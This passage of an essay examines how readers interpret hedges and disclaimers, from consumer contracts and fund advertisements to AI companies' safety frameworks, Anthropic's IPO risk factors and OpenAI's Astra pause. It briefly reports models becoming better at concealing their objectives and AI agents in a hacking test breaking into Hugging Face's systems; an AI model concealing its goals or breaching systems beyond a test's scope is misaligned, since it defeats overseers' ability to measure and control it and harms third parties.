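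Information about the law changed many of these answers. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers told some participants that in William's state, a buyer who had relied on a seller's deceptive statement might be able to get out of the contract, even if the contract contradicted the statement. The share who would have taken legal action rose from 15% to 52%. Participants who got this information were also less inclined to think that William had consented or that it was fair to make him pay. Much of their reluctance to act seems to come from a mistake about the law. The researchers warn that a public campaign would probably have less effect than the information in the survey did.

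Participants may have held this mistaken view less firmly than the 84% suggests. At the end of the survey, 62% of those who had read about the lie and the fine print but received no legal information thought that a deceived buyer might be able to get out of the contract. Although the word "might" made this easy to accept, many participants seem to have had some idea of the rule without applying it to William.

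### Qualifiers inside an advertising claim

William's fee was in a separate document from the dealer's promise. Many hedges, though, are in the same sentence as the claim they weaken, as when an AI company says that it "aims to" test its models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study that tested a hedge in the same sentence as the claim, using an advertisement for windows. It published the study in connection with its investigations of five companies that had made unsupported claims about energy savings.

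*Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim* (Hastak and Murphy, 2012) reports on interviews with 360 homeowners at shopping malls in five states. The original advertisement said that the windows were "proven to save up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. A second version left out "up to." A third kept "up to" and added that the average owner saves about 25%. Each person saw one version, handed it back and then answered questions about it.

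| | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%," average 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the ad promised 47%, with no qualifier | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Said the ad promised "up to 47%" | 26.3% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Said the ad implied that at least half of users would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Average estimate of what users really save | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

More people dropped the qualifier than repeated it. Some may have said "47%" as shorthand, since they were answering from memory. But the qualifier had no detectable effect on people's estimates of how many users would save that much or of the average saving. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the 13-point difference in the first row narrowly missed statistical significance.

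The sentence about the average helped only some readers. About a quarter of those who saw it mentioned the 25% figure, and the share who believed that all or almost all users would save about 47% fell from 26% to 13%, but the average estimate barely changed. Readers can evidently remember an impressive figure even when they see an accurate one next to it.

Unlike William's judges, who knew what his contract said, these homeowners were mistaken about the text. The result also seems to conflict with the 1994 handbook experiment by Schmedemann and Parks, in which the strength of the verb mattered a lot. But those respondents compared many versions of a promise, while each homeowner saw only one advertisement. Readers of a company's safety policy also usually see only one version. However, a savings figure is easier to remember than a verb, so the two kinds of hedge may work differently.

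Consumers can also be wrong about terms they have not read. Ayres and Schwartz (2013), in *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, asked Facebook users what they thought the site's terms of use contained. The users judged many provisions correctly but were too optimistic about a few, like workers who expect more protection than they have.

### Why workers and consumers seem to disagree

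People generally thought it unfair to charge William the fees, just as many workers think it unfair to fire someone without a good reason. But most expected a court to make William pay, whereas Kim's respondents expected the law to prevent such firings.

Neither reaction is unusual. Wilkinson-Ryan (2012), in *Legal Promise and Psychological Contract*, cites evidence that people who do not know a legal rule assume it matches their own sense of right and wrong. She also finds that they expect courts to enforce contracts as written. These assumptions conflict when a written term is unfair, and several differences between the studies might explain which one prevails.

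Differences in what the studies measured can explain only part of the conflict between the consumer studies and Kim's survey. The credit card experiment measured blame, while Kim's survey measured beliefs about the law. But Furth-Matzkin and Sommers asked about law and fairness separately, and their legal question, about what a court would decide, was nearly the same as Kim's.

Signing is a more plausible explanation. William signed his contract, and people with noncompetes mostly believe them enforceable and have usually signed them. Kim's form included no statement that the worker had signed the manual. The boat experiment shows that a signature makes people less willing to back out, but it did not measure what people thought a court would do.

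People also think a term can bind a buyer who hasn't signed anything. The customer in the phone-plan story had only clicked through the policy, but participants who read that story first thought she was at least as bound as participants who read the car-loan story first thought the borrower was. The stories differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it counts against Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman's doubt that a click feels like a commitment in the way a signature does. The public neither signs nor clicks through an AI company's safety framework, and none of these experiments tested a document like that.

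The type of term might also matter, since William's contract imposes a fee on the reader, while an at-will disclaimer frees the employer that wrote it. An experiment by Stolle and Slain (1997), which Wilkinson-Ryan summarizes, found that a term freeing its writer can discourage people too. This is evidence against the idea that people take their own obligations literally but are skeptical when a company excuses itself. Participants read a health club's contract and imagined that they had been injured there. Half of the contracts included a clause freeing the club from liability, even for its own negligence. Participants who read the clause were less likely to say they would seek compensation or legal advice, although they did not think the contract any less fair. According to Wilkinson-Ryan's 2012 article, a court would almost certainly not have enforced the clause. The experiment did not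 compare the clause with a term that burdens the reader.

The best-supported explanation is that workers and consumers start with different beliefs about the law. Most of Kim's respondents thought the law forbade the dismissal before they saw the disclaimer. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's participants were less sure of the law. When the contract did not mention the fee, their average answer on whether a court would require payment was 3.55, only a little below the neutral point, even though the seller had promised no fee. A written term can more easily settle a question on which people have no firm view. This may also explain why the handbook promise mattered in Schmedemann's experiment.

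Kim tested part of this explanation by asking people for their views before and after they read a disclaimer. In the consumer experiments, each person saw only one version of a story, so the results cannot show whether people who already expected a court to help William were harder to discourage. Kim also surveyed benefit claimants, while Furth-Matzkin and Sommers mostly surveyed online participants, who tend to be younger and better educated.

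This also doesn't explain where the different beliefs come from. The people who judged William's case thought it was unfair but didn't expect the law to protect him, so a sense of unfairness is not enough to create that expectation. Experience may also play a part. Kim argues that workers mistake employers' usual practice for a legal rule. Consumers may make the same mistake, since companies usually do collect the fees in their contracts. This explanation would combine Kim's account with Wilkinson-Ryan's, but neither of them tested it.

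People may accept good news about the law more easily than bad news. William's judges quickly accepted that the law might help him, which most of them would have thought fair. Wilkinson-Ryan describes a divorce study with less welcome information, in which participants learned that a spouse's misconduct doesn't affect how a court divides property but still predicted that the judge would consider it. Unwelcome information can still have an effect, since DiMatteo and colleagues found that people who learned about dismissal law were less inclined to sue. But learning that an AI company's safety commitments are voluntary would also be bad news to someone who assumes a regulator will enforce them, and one clear statement may not be enough to convince her.

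## How investors read disclaimers and cautionary statements

Securities law relies on the kind of clear statement that may fail to convince consumers. A company that sells shares in the United States must describe the investment's risks, and courts often accept those warnings as a defense when investors later complain that the company sounded too optimistic. This is fair only if investors absorb the warnings. Researchers have tested whether they do mostly with advertisements for mutual funds, which pool and invest many people's money.

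### Warnings in mutual-fund advertisements

Fund companies advertise the funds that have recently done best, and investors put a lot of money into them, although high past returns are a poor guide to future ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires these advertisements to warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested the required warning and found that it made people no less willing to invest in the advertised fund and did not lower the returns they expected.

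They also tested a stronger warning, that funds that had outperformed their peers in the past "generally do not outperform them in the future." According to FA Magazine's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading* (2010), this warning worked better but did not completely dissuade the student participants. The researchers acknowledged that even this result was probably too favorable, because the students would have read the advertisements more carefully than someone flipping through a magazine.

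The required warning probably fails because it corrects a mistake that few people make, which is thinking that a fund's returns are guaranteed. Many people think that a fund that has done well will probably keep doing well, and only the stronger warning contradicts that. Kim's disclaimer had a similar weakness, because it did not address the workers' mistake about the law.

In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) ran seven experiments on the same kind of advertisement. They found that investors understood the SEC's disclosure but misapplied it because they believed a run of good results would continue. A stronger, less ambiguous disclosure weakened investors' preference for funds with longer runs.

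These investors read an accurate warning correctly and still made a bad forecast. Their mistake had little to do with the law. A reader of an AI company's safety framework could likewise understand that the company may change its policy and still expect that it won't. That expectation might be more sensible than the investors' was, since a company's past conduct is probably a better guide to its future conduct than a fund's past returns are to its future returns.

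Palmiter and Taha (2012) recommend in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising* that the SEC at least require a stronger warning and seriously consider banning performance advertisements again, as it once did. Explaining the case for a ban to FA Magazine, Taha asked why the data should be allowed at all if a good disclosure is one that gets people to disregard it. In a later article, Taha extends this argument to consumer products. A ban would be a poor remedy for safety commitments, because a company that could not publish its commitments would also be harder to criticize for breaking them.

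### The reasonable investor and puffery

In a securities case, a court asks what a reasonable investor would have made of the company's words, not only what the person suing believed. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material, and so can support a claim, if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Judges tend to imagine this investor as someone who investigates what she buys, weighs the risks calmly and ignores a salesman's enthusiasm.

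*Is Puffery Material to Investors?* (Padfield, 2007) describes one result of this standard, the puffery doctrine. Investors cannot sue over vague statements of corporate optimism, because courts assume no reasonable investor would rely on them. Judges routinely dismiss claims on this ground before trial, so a jury never considers what investors thought. Courts have often treated broad statements about environmental and social responsibility as puffery, and might well treat a company's "commitment" to AI safety the same way. A statement that the company tests every model before release is more specific, and an investor could prove it false.

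Padfield surveyed actual investors to test the courts' presumption that investors ignore puffery, and his article is part of a body of academic criticism of the puffery doctrine. *Puffery on the Market* (2017) is more favorable to the courts. It analyzes 233 federal decisions from 2009 to 2013 and finds that judges gave little concrete reasoning for the presumption, but it also reports an experiment in which the presumption was correct in most instances.

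The experiment is better evidence than the survey of what investors do. A survey question about a cheerful statement draws attention to it, so people may call it important even if they would have skipped over it when buying shares. But one statement in an experiment cannot reproduce years of interviews, essays and announcements about safety. Huang argues in *Moody Investing and the Supreme Court* that the legal standard should take account of how moods affect investors. Repeated reassurance might affect investors' moods even if no single sentence changed a decision.

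Courts thus assume that investors ignore vague praise and pay attention to warnings. The experiments support the assumption about praise better than the one about warnings.

### What a warning protects, and the exception for IPOs

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor that protects companies from some private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. A company can qualify by labeling the statement as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could cause a different outcome. Even without the warnings, an investor has to prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false.

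The statutory safe harbor expressly excludes initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. A company going public can still use an older, judge-made doctrine called "bespeaks caution," under which a sufficiently specific warning can keep a forecast from being misleading. But neither the safe harbor nor the doctrine excuses a false statement about the present or the past.

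IPO investors also have an unusually strong claim. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue the company over a material falsehood in its registration statement, the document it files with the SEC before selling the shares. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or, usually, that they read the document. The New Jersey court gave workers a similar advantage when it presumed that they rely on their handbooks.

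Investors would have more trouble suing over a change of policy, because securities law gives them a right to honest information about a commitment but no right to make the company keep it. If a company accurately describes its safety policy when it sells shares and weakens the policy a year later, the description was still true when investors bought. They would have to show something more, for example that the company was already planning the change and hid it.

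A warning can be misleading if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let Facebook shareholders pursue a claim that the company had warned its users' data *could* be misused when it knew this had already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on the question.

### Anthropic's commitments and its warnings

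Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public on October 26, 2026. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company tells investors that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It calls this structure consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It also created a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of the board. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

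The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing, which are the warnings a company must give about its business, run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). At 250 words a minute, they would take more than four and a half hours to read.

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is a separate document that took effect in July. The table pairs some of the policy's plans with warnings in the filing on the same subject. The table draws on Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

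| Plan in the safety policy | Warning to investors |
|---|---|
| Treat a doubling of the pace of AI progress, observed or expected, as a safety threshold | Anthropic may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
| Record critical AI development work, and use AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside the company | Anthropic may lose visibility into some processes, which people may find difficult to understand and control |
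| Systematically assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend | Models have become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure alignment may decline |
| Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them | People could misuse the models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure |

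Each warning is consistent with the plan next to it. Anthropic can fully intend to record its development work and still doubt that anyone will be able to understand the records. Someone who reads both columns learns that the company is committing to an effort that may fail, whereas the policy alone might lead them to expect success.

These warnings also differ from an at-will disclaimer, which an employer uses to keep its freedom to act as it likes. Anthropic is warning that it may be unable to do what it wants. The nearest equivalent to a disclaimer is in the safety policy itself, where Anthropic makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic also used its freedom to change the policy in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research,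 according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Some of the warnings are about how taking safety seriously could hurt the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes one that Anthropic's stance could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." A shareholder who cares only about profit may therefore worry that Anthropic will keep its commitments. Members of the public who rely on those commitments for their safety have the opposite worry, but the risk factors were not written for them.

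Two experienced readers interpreted the filing differently. Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public, and quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A court would have to decide what a reasonable investor would conclude from the filing.

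### The November amendments

Zinner compared versions of Anthropic's warnings about accelerating AI research, which the company revised twice in two weeks. On October 26, the company warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterward and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than on its current models' performance. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

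The November 2 change is small but useful. The original sentence only warned investors that something might go wrong, as the required warning in a fund advertisement does, and most of them would accept that without changing their forecast. The added words disclosed that something had already gone wrong. Investors could also have criticized the original sentence as Facebook's shareholders criticized Facebook's warning. Anthropic corrected it before selling any shares to the public, so IPO buyers had the fuller version.

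The November 10 statement is easier to misunderstand. According to Semafor, Anthropic's earlier policy would have required it to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The newer policy allows more flexible responses. An investor who remembered the earlier policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic now had to stop training, but Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

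The threshold is also technical. Zinner explains that it requires two years of normal progress in a single year, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the speed-up. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had published a report saying it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected rate of progress. A reader who saw only one could easily be misled.

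Investors also had little evidence to check the announcement against. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. The November announcement relied on forecasts, and METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted them. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

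A determination based on forecasts is partly an opinion, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it proves wrong. The company can still be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion and the omission misleads a reasonable investor. So if the acceleration never comes, investors would need to show that Anthropic concealed something important about how it reached its view.

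Some investors may not have taken the announcement as a warning. Mowshowitz describes self-improving AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. News that research is accelerating may therefore sound like a promise of growth. People in the fund experiments responded to impressive returns despite the caution printed with them. Some of Anthropic's investors may have done the same, though no experiment has tested how investors read this filing.

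### Lawsuits over AI safety statements

No investor appears to have sued an AI developer in 2025 or 2026 over the contents of its safety framework. Anthropic's public shareholders have had little time to do so, because the company expected trading to begin on November 19. Investors normally sue after the share price falls, when they have losses to recover.

Investors and the SEC have brought claims over other statements about AI. In August 2025, Tesla shareholders filed a proposed class action in Texas alleging that the company hid the risk that its self-driving vehicles were dangerous. Because those vehicles are already on the road, crashes and traffic violations provide evidence about their safety. An investor who sued over a safety framework might have to rely on unpublished internal tests and forecasts.

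In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering technology to drive-through restaurants, over misleading statements about what the technology could do without human help. Presto accepted an order to stop such violations, without admitting or denying the findings, and paid no penalty. The statements were about capability rather than safety, but they were specific enough for a regulator to check.

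### Retail and professional investors

Anthropic may have sold as much as $16 billion of stock to retail investors, meaning individuals who invest their own money. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026), and set aside up to 20% for retail investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). The participants in the fund experiments were individuals, not professionals, so the results are more relevant to these buyers than to the institutions that could buy the rest.

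Retail investors may also misunderstand the regulator's role. Anthropic announced that the SEC had declared its registration statement "effective," which sounds like approval. The cover of the filing carries a standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. An investor who overlooks this notice misunderstands the text, but one who reads it may still misunderstand the law by assuming that the government would never let a company sell shares on the basis of a faulty document. The workers who read Kim's disclaimer made a similar mistake.

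Professional investors have lawyers and analysts who can compare versions of a filing and notice a deleted sentence. Before an IPO, large institutions can often question management directly, and could have asked Anthropic which future models it had in mind when it said it had met the threshold. They will have less of an advantage now that the company is public, because the SEC's Regulation FD generally bars a listed company from giving analysts and large shareholders important information that it withholds from everyone else.

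Expertise also cannot make up for missing evidence. A fund manager may understand every clause of the November amendment and still have no way to judge the forecasts behind it. If she cares mainly about the share price over the next few months, she may not need to judge them, because a weaker safety policy could increase the danger to other people while leaving the price unchanged or even raising it.

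## What AI safety commitments say and how the public and policymakers take them

People who own no shares in an AI company have little reason to read its prospectus, so to learn what it has promised about safety, they have to read its safety framework or a news report about it. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organization GovAI.

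### Promises and hedges in the frameworks

The table classifies five passages from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), currently at version 3.4, and three from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). OpenAI was still applying that version's thresholds in September 2026.

| Passage | Place | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Page 11 | Firm promise |
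| Anthropic: its safety goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Page 3 | Statement of intention |
| Anthropic: it will delay development "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Page 17, appendix | Condition on rivals |
| Anthropic: the chief executive and a designated officer "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate | Page 13 | Grant of discretion |
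| Anthropic: "We will continually update the RSP" | Page 3 | Right to amend |
| OpenAI: "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" | Page 1 | Firm promise, to a standard OpenAI judges |
| OpenAI: "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Page 6 | Firm promise, in a column of "guidelines" |
| OpenAI: its leadership "can approve or reject" the recommendations of its safety advisers | Page 3 | Grant of discretion |

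Anthropic's firmest promises are about procedure. For example, it promises to publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models, at least every six months, and anyone can check whether it does. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is closer to what the public cares about, but OpenAI decides when the safeguards meet that standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on an AI safety forum, concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't set a level of assurance.

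Anthropic promises that when it describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it will either keep its practices in line with the description or track and report noteworthy changes. This promise is hard to classify because it uses "will," as a firm promise does, yet Anthropic can keep it by reporting that it has stopped doing what it described. Readers who judge a promise mainly by its verb, as many did in the 1994 handbook experiment, could easily think it firmer than it is.

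Both companies also make some commitments depend on their rivals. Anthropic will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It also promises to delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, but only if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. If a single rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, but not to delay.

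These conditions became more important in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model that crosses this threshold counts as highly capable. But OpenAI and Google make models of similar strength, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. The policy's most demanding promise may therefore still require nothing of Anthropic.

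AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This condition is on page 12 of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says it would acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

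Anthropic's main hedges are easier to find than OpenAI's. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary in the first sentence and explains on the same page that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. A reader who stopped after the first page of OpenAI's framework would see the promise not to deploy, but not the leadership's power to reject safety advice or the clause about rivals.

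Even a careful reader of Anthropic's policy can soon be out of date, because the company has issued nine versions, five of them in 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Other changes reduced what Anthropic had promised. In version 3.4, it guarantees the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, whereas it had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

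### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most controversial change to its safety policy in February 2026. It had opened the previous version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks at acceptable levels. Under a later section, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place, it would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

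The exception was in footnote 17, on page 13, attached to a paragraph about how Anthropic changes the policy. If another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards." It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and Anthropic widened it in the second version of the policy, in 2024.

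Version 3.0 removed the opening commitment and the general promise to pause, leaving the commitments that depend on competitors. The current version adds a statement of intention that Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky gives his own reasons for the change, which he led. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach capabilities for which the old policy required protection against government-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time except by pausing, potentially for years, and thought a pause by one company would do little good while others continued. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid concluding that a model was dangerous, because that conclusion would trigger very burdensome requirements.

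Karnofsky also doubts that a company can tell when to pause. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects such uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

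Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They came to see it more favorably, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic had also kept its existing safeguards and promised more public reporting.

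Other critics were angrier. Some argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Some said that Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had relied on it. Those specifics would matter in a handbook case, where a court may consider what managers said as well as the handbook's text.

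Karnofsky concedes that the old policy made it "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Williams and Freund agree that many people read it this way and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Even some people who follow AI safety closely misunderstood the policy.

It is less clear what kind of mistake they made. Some may have misunderstood the text because they missed the footnote. Others may have known that Anthropic could change the policy but wrongly predicted that it would not, which is a mistake about the company rather than the text or the law. The new policy corrects the first problem by moving the main hedge from a footnote to the introduction. It can do little about the second, because readers can know that a company has the right to change its policy and still trust it not to.

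Anthropic dropped another commitment at the same time. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had made the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals acceptably low. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like." Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement.

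Two facts weigh against the idea that Anthropic dropped the rule because it was about to apply, though the timing might suggest it. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage even though it had decided the rule did not require one.

### OpenAI's promise to halt development

OpenAI's promise to halt development faced its first real test on August 7, 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an upcoming model called Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework's guideline is to halt further development of such a model until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls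 that would meet a critical standard.

OpenAI paused internal Astra activities that fell short of its stricter security requirements and continued others. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Some Astra training already met the stricter requirements, but a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

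OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model had critical capabilities and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise. On August 7 it had not yet concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* suitable safeguards, which may take much less time than building them. A stricter reader could reply that OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on August 7 and resumed only after setting out a complete critical standard. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document about its legal duties, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, which gives this reader some support.

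In either case, OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. The framework probably contributed to that decision, but so did a security incident involving another unreleased OpenAI model. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI might have paused some of its training after that incident even without the framework.

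News coverage could make a company's promise seem stronger than its wording supports. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework." The company did have such a rule, but a reader who saw only the word "required" might assume a regulator would enforce it.

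OpenAI also announced on August 18 that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite. The first model to reach the critical level therefore led OpenAI both to apply its rules and to start changing them. The new rules could be stricter, since OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes how it contains, monitors and tests models from research to release.

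### Trust in companies and belief that promises bind them

Polls on trust don't measure whether people think these promises are binding. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Some of these people may still assume that the law makes AI companies follow their published safety policies, while others may trust a company even though they know that nothing compels it to do so.

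Many workers may likewise distrust their employers and still believe the law protects their jobs, as Estlund suggested. Low trust in AI companies therefore does not show that the public has noticed the hedges in the companies' frameworks.

Researchers could test what people believe by showing them the opening sentence of Anthropic's 2025 policy, with and without the footnote about rivals, and asking whether the policy allows Anthropic to continue without the promised safeguards, whether the law would allow it, and whether Anthropic will do it. If people understand the footnote, it should change their answers to the first question. If most people still thought the law would stop Anthropic, they would be making the same kind of mistake as most of Kim's respondents.

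The reactions to Anthropic's change are a poor substitute for such an experiment. People who write about a company's safety policy are more interested in it than most of the public, and those who felt misled had more reason to comment than those who had never expected a pause. The reactions show that some informed readers took the commitment as binding, but not how common that view was.

### Whether companies keep their promises

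A company's record could give readers a reason to trust even a commitment that no court would enforce. Anthropic reviewed its own record in October 2024 and found that it had fallen short of its policy in a few ways:

- It had completed one set of evaluations three days late.
- It had changed some of the tasks it used to test whether models could work autonomously, without updating the policy, which arguably required it to.
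- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.
- Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for.

Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. Its new policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin, which Anthropic thought its methods could not yet measure. An outsider could see this as sensible learning, as a company loosening rules it had found hard to follow, or as both. The review was Anthropic's own, so it could include only the failures that Anthropic had noticed and chosen to disclose. The company has since promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether those procedures kept its models safe.

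In 2023 the White House obtained an earlier set of voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as testing their models and protecting model weights from theft. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and other outside researchers graded 16 companies on these, using what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. A company may have had good security that it kept private, so the scores are a better measure of what the public could verify than of what companies did.

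An unenforceable commitment can still change what a company does. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic's policy was never meant to depend on ironclad promises, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard. He credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping people make chemical and biological weapons. That required many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal. His evidence comes from inside the company and he helped design this kind of policy, but he also describes the policy's failures. For example, he thinks it may have led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security work.

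### SB 53 and the compliance documents

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models, how they manage that risk, or whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

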